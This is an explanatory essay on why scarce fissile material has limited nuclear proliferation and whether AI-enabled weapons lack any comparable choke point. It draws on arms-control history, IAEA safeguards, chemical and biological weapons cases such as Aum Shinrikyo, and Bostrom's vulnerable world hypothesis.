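# Fissile material, software and robots: what limits the spread of nuclear and AI-enabled weapons

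## The argument from scarce nuclear material to AI-enabled weapons

All nuclear weapons, including those that also use fusion, contain fissile material, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Making either requires large, expensive plants, and governments have built a system of inspections and export rules around them. AI-enabled weapons are a newer and looser category that covers any weapon whose military effect depends on machine-learning software, whether or not a human approves each attack. It includes drones that steer themselves onto a target chosen by an operator as well as drones that choose the target. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, and the drones are made largely of civilian parts.

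Over the past decade, a number of researchers and policy analysts have argued that if scarce material has kept nuclear weapons in few hands, and AI-enabled weapons need no scarce material, then AI-enabled weapons should end up in many hands. This argument depends on a good deal of physics and history.

### Why a bomb needs fissile material

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits in two, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* puts the energy from one fission at a hundred million times that of a typical chemical reaction.

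An explosion requires each fission to cause, on average, more than one further fission. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) lists three ways a neutron can fail to contribute to the explosion: it escapes from the material, a nucleus absorbs it without splitting, or it slows down before causing a fission. Escape is why there is a minimum quantity of material, called the critical mass. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of metal but leave only through its surface, so a small lump loses too large a share of them.

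Beyond that point, growth is exponential. If each fission causes two more, the number doubles at every step, and the panel's experts estimate that 80 doublings can take place in a millionth of a second. The last step alone produces 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, fissions. Adding the earlier steps brings the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁴, close to the number of atoms in one kilogram of uranium-235. Roughly a kilogram of material fissioned in each of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fissioning a kilogram releases as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT.

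No amount of natural uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, a heavier isotope (a form of the same element with more neutrons in its nucleus), which absorbs or slows neutrons without keeping the explosive reaction going. Uranium with 6 percent uranium-235 could in principle sustain an explosive reaction, but only in an infinite mass. Weapons experts have advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, that a bomb of practical size needs more than 20 percent. That figure is the usual threshold for "highly enriched" uranium, and weapons typically use 90 percent or more.

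Natural uranium can run a reactor if a substance such as graphite slows the neutrons to speeds at which they split uranium-235 more readily. The reactor releases the energy gradually. As it runs, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, the other bomb material.

### Why making the material is the hard part

A weapons programme therefore has two routes, each with a difficult industrial step. On the uranium route, that step is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so nearly every method that has worked relies on the difference in their weight, which is only about one percent. In gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps force a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, each of which shifts the mixture by a few tenths of a percent. Newer plants need hundreds or thousands of centrifuges,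 which spin the gas until it presses on the wall with more than 100,000 times the force of gravity.

The difficult step on the plutonium route is reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains that reprocessing is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, so ordinary chemistry can separate them. But used fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

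The principle of the bomb was never much of a secret. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment well before Hiroshima. The American authorities left the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the production plants out of their official accounts. Wellerstein argues that Germany's wartime effort failed because it never came close to becoming an industrial programme, although German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding.

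Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear bombs, shows where the effort went. The figures below run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which relies on a history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Where the money went | Cost at the time ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: three uranium enrichment plants | 1,005 | 53% |
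| Oak Ridge: headquarters, utilities, laboratories | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford: plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos: weapon design | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The share spent on producing fissile material depends slightly on what is counted. The enrichment plants and Hanford accounted for 74 percent. Including the rest of Oak Ridge, which existed largely to serve the enrichment plants, raises the figure to 84 percent. Wellerstein puts it at "some 80%". Los Alamos, the laboratory that dominates most popular histories, accounted for 4 percent.

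These shares come from one programme carried out in a great hurry. The United States tried three enrichment technologies in parallel, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* recounts, and built a plutonium industry at the same time. A later country could choose one method and spend far less. The categories of "material" and "knowledge" also overlap here, since much of what the plants required was engineering know-how that no physics textbook contained. Still, the ranking of difficulties has lasted, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials continues to regard the production of fissile material as "the main technical barrier" to acquiring nuclear weapons. That judgement does not address how much politics matters.

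### The nine nuclear-armed states

Nine states have crossed that barrier and have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they held a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

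The first five count as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, because they tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa also built nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Another 186 states belong to the treaty as members without nuclear weapons, and no armed group has ever acquired one.

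### From nuclear scarcity to AI-enabled abundance

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015) was an early statement of the contrast between nuclear and AI-enabled weapons. In it, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They wrote that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". The signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce the weapons, which would eventually reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. They compared the result to the Kalashnikov rifle. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were among those who signed, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

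The political scientist Sarah Kreps developed the argument in *Democratizing Harm* (2021), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She argues that nuclear proliferation was a "comparatively easy" problem because a bomb takes money, natural resources and scientific expertise that only a wealthy and capable state can combine. The powerful states that hold the technology also have strong reasons to keep it from others. According to Kreps, AI needs less capital and less specialised science, some of its algorithms are open source, and companies and universities drive its development more than governments do. She concludes that outright bans would be unenforceable and puts more hope in narrower measures, such as having manufacturers program drones to restrict where they can fly.

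Kreps lists fissile material under "natural resources", as one obstacle among several. It matters much more to Felix Choussat, who writes mainly about AI systems that help people design weapons. Choussat (2025), in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception to the danger: even if AI supplied all the missing expertise, a would-be nuclear power would still face "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment" and of large-scale manufacturing. Choussat sees no such minimum cost for swarms of autonomous drones, and lists them among the "cheap superweapons" that AI could make possible. Radio jamming would no longer reliably stop drones whose software lets them navigate on their own, and coordinated swarms could attack the weak points of a defence.

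Choussat also gives two reasons to expect the software to spread. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, nobody can recall the copies. The software may also spread without such a release. In a reply under *AI and Cheap Weapons*, evidently Choussat's own, the greater worry is that more efficient algorithms will keep lowering the cost of training a dangerous model from scratch. The reply compares this to cryptography, which governments once controlled as a strategic technology and which spread when computing became cheap. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, likewise expects smaller, decentralised models that people can train undetected, and argues that existing rules rest on assumptions about large-scale computing that may stop holding.

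Part of the case is therefore a forecast. Choussat thinks a handful of developers and countries still monopolise the most advanced models, and urges governments to impose controls while that lasts. According to summaries of more recent essays, Choussat still held the general position in 2026 and added that AI is already raising the minimum harm that accessible weapons can do.

### The argument in five premises

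Put together from these sources, and stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A nuclear weapon cannot do without fissile material, and inspectors and suppliers can watch that material and withhold it.
2. This control is a main reason why so few actors have the bomb.
3. AI-enabled weapons can reach a strategic effect comparable to that of nuclear weapons.
4. Nobody can watch and withhold the inputs of AI-enabled weapons in the same way.
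5. No other barrier, such as cost, organisation or political restraint, takes the place of the missing one.

The conclusion is that many more actors could acquire weapons of this strategic weight.

The nuclear premises serve as evidence for a general rule that controlling a scarce input limits the spread of a weapon. If the bomb stayed rare for some other reason, we could infer much less from the lack of an equivalent input for AI. Without the claim about strategic effect, the argument could still show that a dangerous weapon will spread, as assault rifles did, but the comparison with the bomb would be much weaker. The conclusion concerns what actors could acquire and leaves open whether they would want to.

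Critics dispute each premise, and some of them share the general worry. Robichaud (2023), in the magazine *Asterisk*, agrees that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor, but doubts that withholding them stops a determined state, since even countries of modest means, such as North Korea and Pakistan, got the bomb. Robichaud explains the small number of nuclear states by saying that the vast majority of states weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against the bomb, while the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp objects that states can build centrifuges without the foreign supplies that export controls withhold. The argument's proponents disagree about whether AI-enabled weapons would have a comparable strategic effect, as Choussat writes of superweapons and Kreps only of "asymmetric advantages" over states. Robichaud also questions the premise that AI has no controllable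 input, suggesting that computing power is most likely the limiting factor and that outsiders can locate and observe the large clusters of servers that supply it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz disputes the premise that nothing else stands in the way, holding that money and organisational ability decide which actors can turn a new technology into military power. Robichaud disputes it too, crediting shared norms with keeping many leaders from weapons that were within their reach.

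## What makes a weapon's input controllable

The argument's claims about fissile material and AI both depend on whether outsiders can monitor an input and withhold it. Scarcity alone doesn't determine this, because a rare input may have a common substitute, and a chemical that industry uses by the tonne may come from a few plants that inspectors can visit. An input that suppliers and inspectors can control is usually called a choke point. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several extend this idea from fissile material to advanced chips.

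Strictly defined, a choke point is an input that passes six tests:

1. Necessity: the weapon needs something to do this input's job.
2. No substitute: nothing else can do that job.
3. Few producers: only a small number of states or companies can make the input.
4. Detection: outsiders can find out who is producing or holding it.
5. Distinguishability: outsiders can tell weapons use from civilian use.
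6. No free copying: someone who has a little of the input cannot turn it into a lot at almost no cost.

Most of these appear in some form in the Arms Control Association's *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens* (2003), where the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker compared fissile materials and pathogens trait by trait. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the term "distinguishability", and Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies their work to AI.

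### What goes wrong when one test fails

If a weapon can be made without a particular input, withholding that input leaves the buyer with a worse weapon instead of no weapon. The nerve gas that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was badly impure, which greatly reduced the death toll, but it still killed people.

A control on an input also fails if buyers can switch to a substitute. Tucker counted two materials used in nuclear weapons but more than 20 pathogens suitable for biological warfare, so even perfect control of one pathogen would leave at least 20 others.

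When an input has many producers, all of them have to cooperate to control it, because a strict rule in one country achieves little if a buyer can order from a country with lax rules. According to the Arms Control Association, roughly 1,500 culture collections worldwide kept and exchanged microbes in 2003, and more than two-thirds did not belong to the federation that urged its members to restrict sensitive samples.

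When detection fails, a state can violate a weapons treaty on a large scale. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then built an illegal programme that employed some 60,000 scientists and technicians by the late 1980s. The treaty had no inspectors. The scale of the programme became clear only when the Cold War ended (Chyba and Greninger, *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, 2004).

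Even when a plant is in full view, an inspector may learn little from it if weapons work looks like civilian work. Daley's example is a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. To find out which, inspectors have to go inside and look closely, and they may see commercial or military secrets unrelated to the treaty. Governments are reluctant to allow that. Daley counts this among the reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, along with political disputes over biodefence and export controls.

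A single theft does more harm when the thief can copy what was stolen. A guard who stops 99 of 100 equal thefts of plutonium has kept 99 percent of the plutonium. With a pathogen or a computer file, the same record may protect nothing, because the one successful thief can make as much as anyone could want. Copying also makes inventories of microbes unreliable, since a scientist can remove a tiny sample to grow elsewhere and leave a stock that looks complete.

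Some of these failures are more serious than others. Governments can at least partly make up for poor detection or a large number of producers by paying for more inspectors and bringing more suppliers into an agreement. It is much harder to see how spending could make up for a good substitute or free copying. The results also depend on who wants the weapon. Chyba and Greninger judged in 2004 that even gas centrifuges, the route to bomb material that spreads most easily, were beyond the capacity of groups without state backing, though not of governments.

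### "Easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had required no input that could be controlled. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Bostrom's version starts the same way, but in it anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

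Szilard would first try secrecy, but his colleagues would ignore a warning without reasons, and giving the reasons would reveal the secret. Suppose he still persuaded Albert Einstein and then President Roosevelt, as in real life, and the government banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities would have to close their physics departments. The displaced students and professors would speculate about the cause, some would work it out, and a few of those would talk. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway.

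The government might then try to restrict the materials. It could not eliminate metal, and although it could ban glassmaking and confiscate windows, broken glass would remain for decades. Some people would also hide batteries before the police could confiscate them. Bostrom expects that such measures would gain political support only after several cities had been destroyed. Enforcement would require paid informants, frequent raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring, and punishments as severe as execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one from scrap.

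Bostrom's imaginary bomb passes some of the six tests. It can't be built without its ingredients, and a battery can't be copied the way software can. Control fails because everyone already has the ingredients and uses them for ordinary purposes. A weapon made entirely of physical parts can therefore be as hard to withhold as one made of software.

"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes, which implies that the luck may not last. The paper's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states become far better at policing their own populations and cooperating with each other. Bostrom considers this an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

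Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If everyone had the means, a world of eight billion people would contain over 8,000 such attackers. If only one person in 10,000 had the means, and means and motive were unrelated, the expected number would fall to 0.8. Scarce material protects cities by keeping the fraction of people with the means small. Means and motive are probably related, though, since people who want to destroy a city will work to acquire the means, so the expected number would be higher than this calculation gives.

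Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help nearly as much. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation, and the number could fall anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, halving would prevent devastation in 5 to 10 percent of cases, which is the range Bostrom gives.

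Bostrom argues that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already widely available. The remaining option is surveillance close enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a device worn around the neck that sends video and sound to be analysed by AI, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system, on the grounds that they are well known.

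The economist Robin Hanson objected to that omission in a 2018 blog post with nearly the same title, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argued that a paper about possible new benefits of stronger government should also cover possible new harms, and that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy. He also had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle score about the same per dollar on a standard index of lethality, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

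The lack of a trend is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already moving towards easy nukes. It is less relevant to the thought experiment, which is about what would follow if a destructive weapon did become easy to make. We would also expect a flat record if the most destructive weapons had stayed hard to make.

Bostrom's story makes both the materials common and the required skill trivial, so any inventive science student could build the bomb. It therefore cannot show how much protection the need for skill would give by itself. Chemical and biological weapons offer some real evidence on that.

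### Chemical precursors and pathogens

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Inspectors enforce it largely by monitoring precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons, and by auditing companies that use some of them in ordinary products. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes the inputs for nerve agents, the most effective chemical weapons, as tightly controlled and without commercial value. That can't be true of every precursor, since some go into ordinary products. The same essay identifies chlorine as a large gap in the system, because it is dangerous and industry needs enormous quantities of it. It also warns that AI could help people find ways to make banned agents without the controlled chemicals, which would further weaken the "no substitute" test.

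Chemical weapons are also hard to produce at scale. According to an assessment published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, making enough of them to cause mass casualties requires a large industrial base and probably the resources of a state, much as a nuclear bomb does. The institute thought a contagious pathogen would take far less time, money and effort.

Pathogens are hard to control by nearly every test. They are cheap to grow, most exist in nature, and they have many legitimate uses in medicine. When Tucker made the comparison, no available technology could detect them from a distance. Smallpox is an exception because it no longer exists in the wild and officially survives in two repositories. Locking up dangerous strains of other pathogens still has some value, because natural strains vary widely in how much harm they can do.

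Governments have taken advantage of the availability of biological materials. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study which concluded that 23 countries had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some point since 1915, whereas only ten states have built nuclear weapons. The comparison makes nuclear controls look more effective than they are, since having a programme falls far short of having a finished weapon and the biological count starts three decades earlier. Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, although the materials remained available to them.

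Chyba and Greninger conclude that civilisation will have to "cope with, rather than shape, its biological future", and emphasise disease surveillance, vaccines and treatment more than denying access. They still favour export controls and better security for the worst pathogens, because they think a measure can be worth having even if it doesn't solve the whole problem.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Armed groups have done little with pathogens, which is puzzling if pathogens are so hard to withhold. The best evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, which began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse and later decided to hasten it. The cult's senior members included doctors and scientists, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It also bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium,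 but never came close to building a nuclear bomb.

In 1990 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, but again there were no known human casualties. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a dangerous strain.

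The cult did kill people with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, an account by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA). The Tokyo subway attack of March 1995 killed 14 and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). The cult had hoped for a far higher toll.

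For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the fullest study, Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the project, said the cult's chemical and biological programmes differed because they needed different kinds of skill. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but biology takes what Danzig called "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked that feel. Rosenau, in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), had already taken the biological programme's failure as a sign that mass-casualty biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had alleged.

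Bad management is a rival explanation for the cult's failure. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. According to CNAS, senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Bleek thinks bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty, and that so much went wrong that fixing any one problem would probably not have been enough. Technical assistance might have removed some of the obstacles, but it would have left Asahara in charge, so it is hard to accept the claim in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that it would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal".

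The sarin attacks are also weak evidence against controlling precursors, because the cult found its materials and equipment on the open market before the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, and Japan banned making or possessing sarin only after the attacks, as ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) reports. The cult's biological programme is slight evidence in favour of even weak controls. The cult avoided ordering from legitimate culture collections, and Bleek presumes this was because investigators could have traced the purchase.

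A lack of skill can hold a group back, but skill is not a choke point, because inspectors cannot count it and a person who passes it on still has it. How long this barrier lasts depends on how easily the next group can learn the skill, hire people who have it or, increasingly, get it from an AI system.

The scores below are rough judgements. Those for fissile material and pathogens are based mainly on Tucker's comparison. Fissile material scores only "partly" on distinguishability because enrichment plants can produce fuel for power reactors as well as material for bombs.

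| Test | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Yes | Yes, for manufactured agents | Yes, for weapons that spread disease |
| No substitute | Yes: two materials in practice | Partly: chlorine and other agents remain | No: more than 20 candidates |
| Few producers | Yes | Partly: few for some nerve-agent inputs, many for common chemicals | No, with smallpox as an exception |
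| Detection | Mostly: measurable stocks, radiation, large plants | Partly: monitoring and company audits | No |
| Distinguishability | Partly | Partly: some have ordinary industrial uses | No |
| No free copying | Yes | Yes | No: they reproduce |

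## How fissile material is controlled

Fissile material does better than chemicals or pathogens on most of the tests for a choke point. That makes control possible, but governments still had to build the controls, and they did so piecemeal, often after something had gone wrong. Most states have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, and inspectors check their records of nuclear material. Exporters refuse some sales and attach conditions to others. Separate programmes guard existing material or remove it from places that don't need it.

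### Points of control on the two routes

Uranium ore is a poor point to apply controls, because many countries mine it and a buyer would still have nearly all the work of making weapons material ahead. The IAEA begins its full accounting once a plant has purified the uranium enough to make fuel or to enrich it. Uranium must be turned into a gas before enrichment, and inspectors can visit the conversion plants that do this. They can also measure what enters and leaves the enrichment plant, and take samples that show whether anyone has enriched uranium further than declared. Suppliers can refuse to sell centrifuges, their parts or the special metals used in them.

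Most of the effort of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5 percent uranium-235 means removing about 121 of those 140. Going on to 20 percent means removing another 15, and going to 60 percent a little over three more. Going from 60 to 90 percent means removing, on average, only roughly half an atom more for every atom of uranium-235.

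Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in "separative work", using a formula that the physicist Paul Dirac derived in the 1940s. The shares below come from that formula and assume a plant whose waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. They also assume that the plant strips the leftovers from its later stages down to the level of natural uranium and reuses them.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Typical use | Effort towards 90% already spent |
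|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 140 | Natural uranium | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | Fuel for power reactors | 78% |
| 20% | 4 | Fuel for some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | 0.7 | None in power reactors | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | Weapons | 100% |

Analysts usually quote rounder figures: three-quarters, nine-tenths and 99 percent. Different assumptions about the waste can change the figure for 5 percent by around ten percentage points, and the others by less.

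A state with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material and has broken no rule. Centrifuges that could supply one large power reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Inspectors can confirm how operators are using an enrichment plant today, but they can't remove its capacity to make weapons material.

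Centrifuges also made enrichment plants easier to hide. Gaseous-diffusion plants drew around 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, while a centrifuge plant draws about 160, roughly the same as a restaurant. Centrifuge plants also leak very little gas, so instruments are of little use for finding them unless someone already knows roughly where to look.

The plutonium route starts with a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat and is hard to conceal. Used fuel comes out of most reactors as separate assemblies that inspectors can count, and its radioactivity makes it hard to steal. Control is fairly easy until reprocessing, which dissolves the fuel and turns the plutonium into liquids and powders that inspectors have to measure instead of count. Suppliers have therefore been particularly reluctant to sell reprocessing plants.

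### The treaty bargain and the IAEA's accounts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that none of it is diverted to weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. None of the five has disarmed, which many other members resent.

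The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explicitly permit or forbid enrichment or reprocessing. A member can build plants for either under inspection, come close to being able to make a bomb, and leave the treaty with three months' notice.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, says that a state's safeguards agreement requires it to provide accounting reports on its nuclear material, design information on its facilities, and access for inspectors to verify both. To check the accounts, inspectors take the opening inventory, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the material they find at the facility. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show tampering.

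Inspections are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to respond. Inspectors judge how much missing material should worry them by a planning figure called the significant quantity, the amount from which they can't rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Material this close to a weapon has to be checked often. The IAEA's guidelines call for verifying a country's highly enriched uranium every month, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*.

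This method is less effective at large reprocessing plants. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent. The uncertainty in the annual balance is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would be only a tenth of that uncertainty. To detect it from the yearly figures alone, inspectors would need measurements accurate to well under 0.1 percent.

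Balancing the material accounts every month helps, but less than it first appears. About 670 kg would pass through the plant in a month, and a 1 percent error on that is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel and the uncertainty over a year is about 23 kg, but if an instrument always reads slightly high, they add up to 80 kg again. A slow, steady loss is therefore harder to detect than a sudden one.

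Inspectors respond by watching the plant as well as measuring the plutonium. A camera or a flow monitor may record an unexplained movement even when the missing amount is too small to show in the accounts. The problem arises only at the few plants that process material in bulk, since inspectors can count the fuel at an ordinary power station piece by piece.

### Undeclared plants

Even perfect accounting covers only the material and plants that the IAEA knows about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report more of its activities, such as making centrifuge parts, and admit inspectors to places where it has declared no nuclear material.

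States can decline the Additional Protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 and twice applied it provisionally, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. Since then, the IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops and cannot estimate how many centrifuges the country has. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

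Iran and the IAEA also disagree about when a state must submit the design of a new nuclear plant. The original safeguards rules let a state wait until about 180 days before uranium arrives, when the building may be almost complete. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the revised rule in 2021, and the IAEA holds that it had no right to do so. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't apply the rule.

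### India's 1974 test and the suppliers' rules

Export controls are meant to act before a state acquires a plant, while inspectors come in afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members to require safeguards on certain nuclear exports, but it doesn't list the items. A group of exporters called the Zangger Committee drew up a list in the early 1970s. It became known as the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards.

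In May 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The suppliers had relied on a promise of peaceful use, without inspections to check it. India described the explosion as peaceful, but the suppliers disagreed with India about what the promise meant.

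Seven supplier states, including France, which had not yet joined the treaty, began meeting in London the following year. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published its guidelines in 1978. These went beyond the trigger list by asking exporters to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers who accepted safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It also began requiring most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, not only on the item sold.

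The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, and its rules are political commitments that each government carries out through its own export licences. It makes decisions by consensus, and in 2008 it exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. Suppliers outside the system are a bigger problem. The black-market network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. Export controls also do little to stop a state that can make the parts itself.

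### The material that already exists

Safeguards and export rules mostly concern new production, but large stocks of fissile material already exist. In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates that the world had about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025.

| Tonnes at the start of 2025 | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
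|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Held by states without nuclear weapons | 4 | 47 |
| Under international safeguards or monitoring | about 8 | 165 |

Less than a tenth of the total is under any international safeguards or monitoring. Even that slightly overstates coverage, because it includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably doesn't inspect at present. Coverage looks much better as a barrier to new states getting the bomb, because all the material belonging to states without nuclear weapons, about 51 tonnes, is under safeguards. Almost all the rest belongs to states that already have nuclear weapons.

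Japan owns 44.4 of the 47 tonnes of plutonium, or about 5,500 significant quantities. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists 21.7 tonnes of Japan's plutonium, nearly half, as held in Britain. Japan is the clearest case of a country that has enough material for a large arsenal, keeps it under inspection, and has not built one.

The main international concern about the uninspected stocks is theft or sale. A significant quantity of plutonium is about one part in 70,000 of the world stock. Protection is largely left to national governments. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material at first dealt mainly with international transport, but an amendment in force since 2016 extended it to material in domestic use and storage. The convention has no inspectors. The IAEA publishes recommendations and sends advisers to countries that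 invite them, but each government decides how many guards and fences it needs, and secrecy makes it hard for others to judge the protection.

Removing the material is more dependable where it is possible. From the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium. Since 1978 an American programme, later joined by others, has helped operators switch to fuel enriched to below 20 percent and return the old fuel. More than a hundred reactors have converted or closed. Highly enriched uranium can also be blended into ordinary reactor fuel, and reversing this requires enriching it again. Plutonium has no equally simple remedy, because it can be chemically separated from most materials it might be mixed with.

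This work is unfinished because states without nuclear weapons still hold 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Germany alone declared 0.42 tonnes in research reactors, close to the weight of the Iranian stock that has caused so much alarm. The main differences are that inspectors know where the German uranium is and few governments doubt what it is for.

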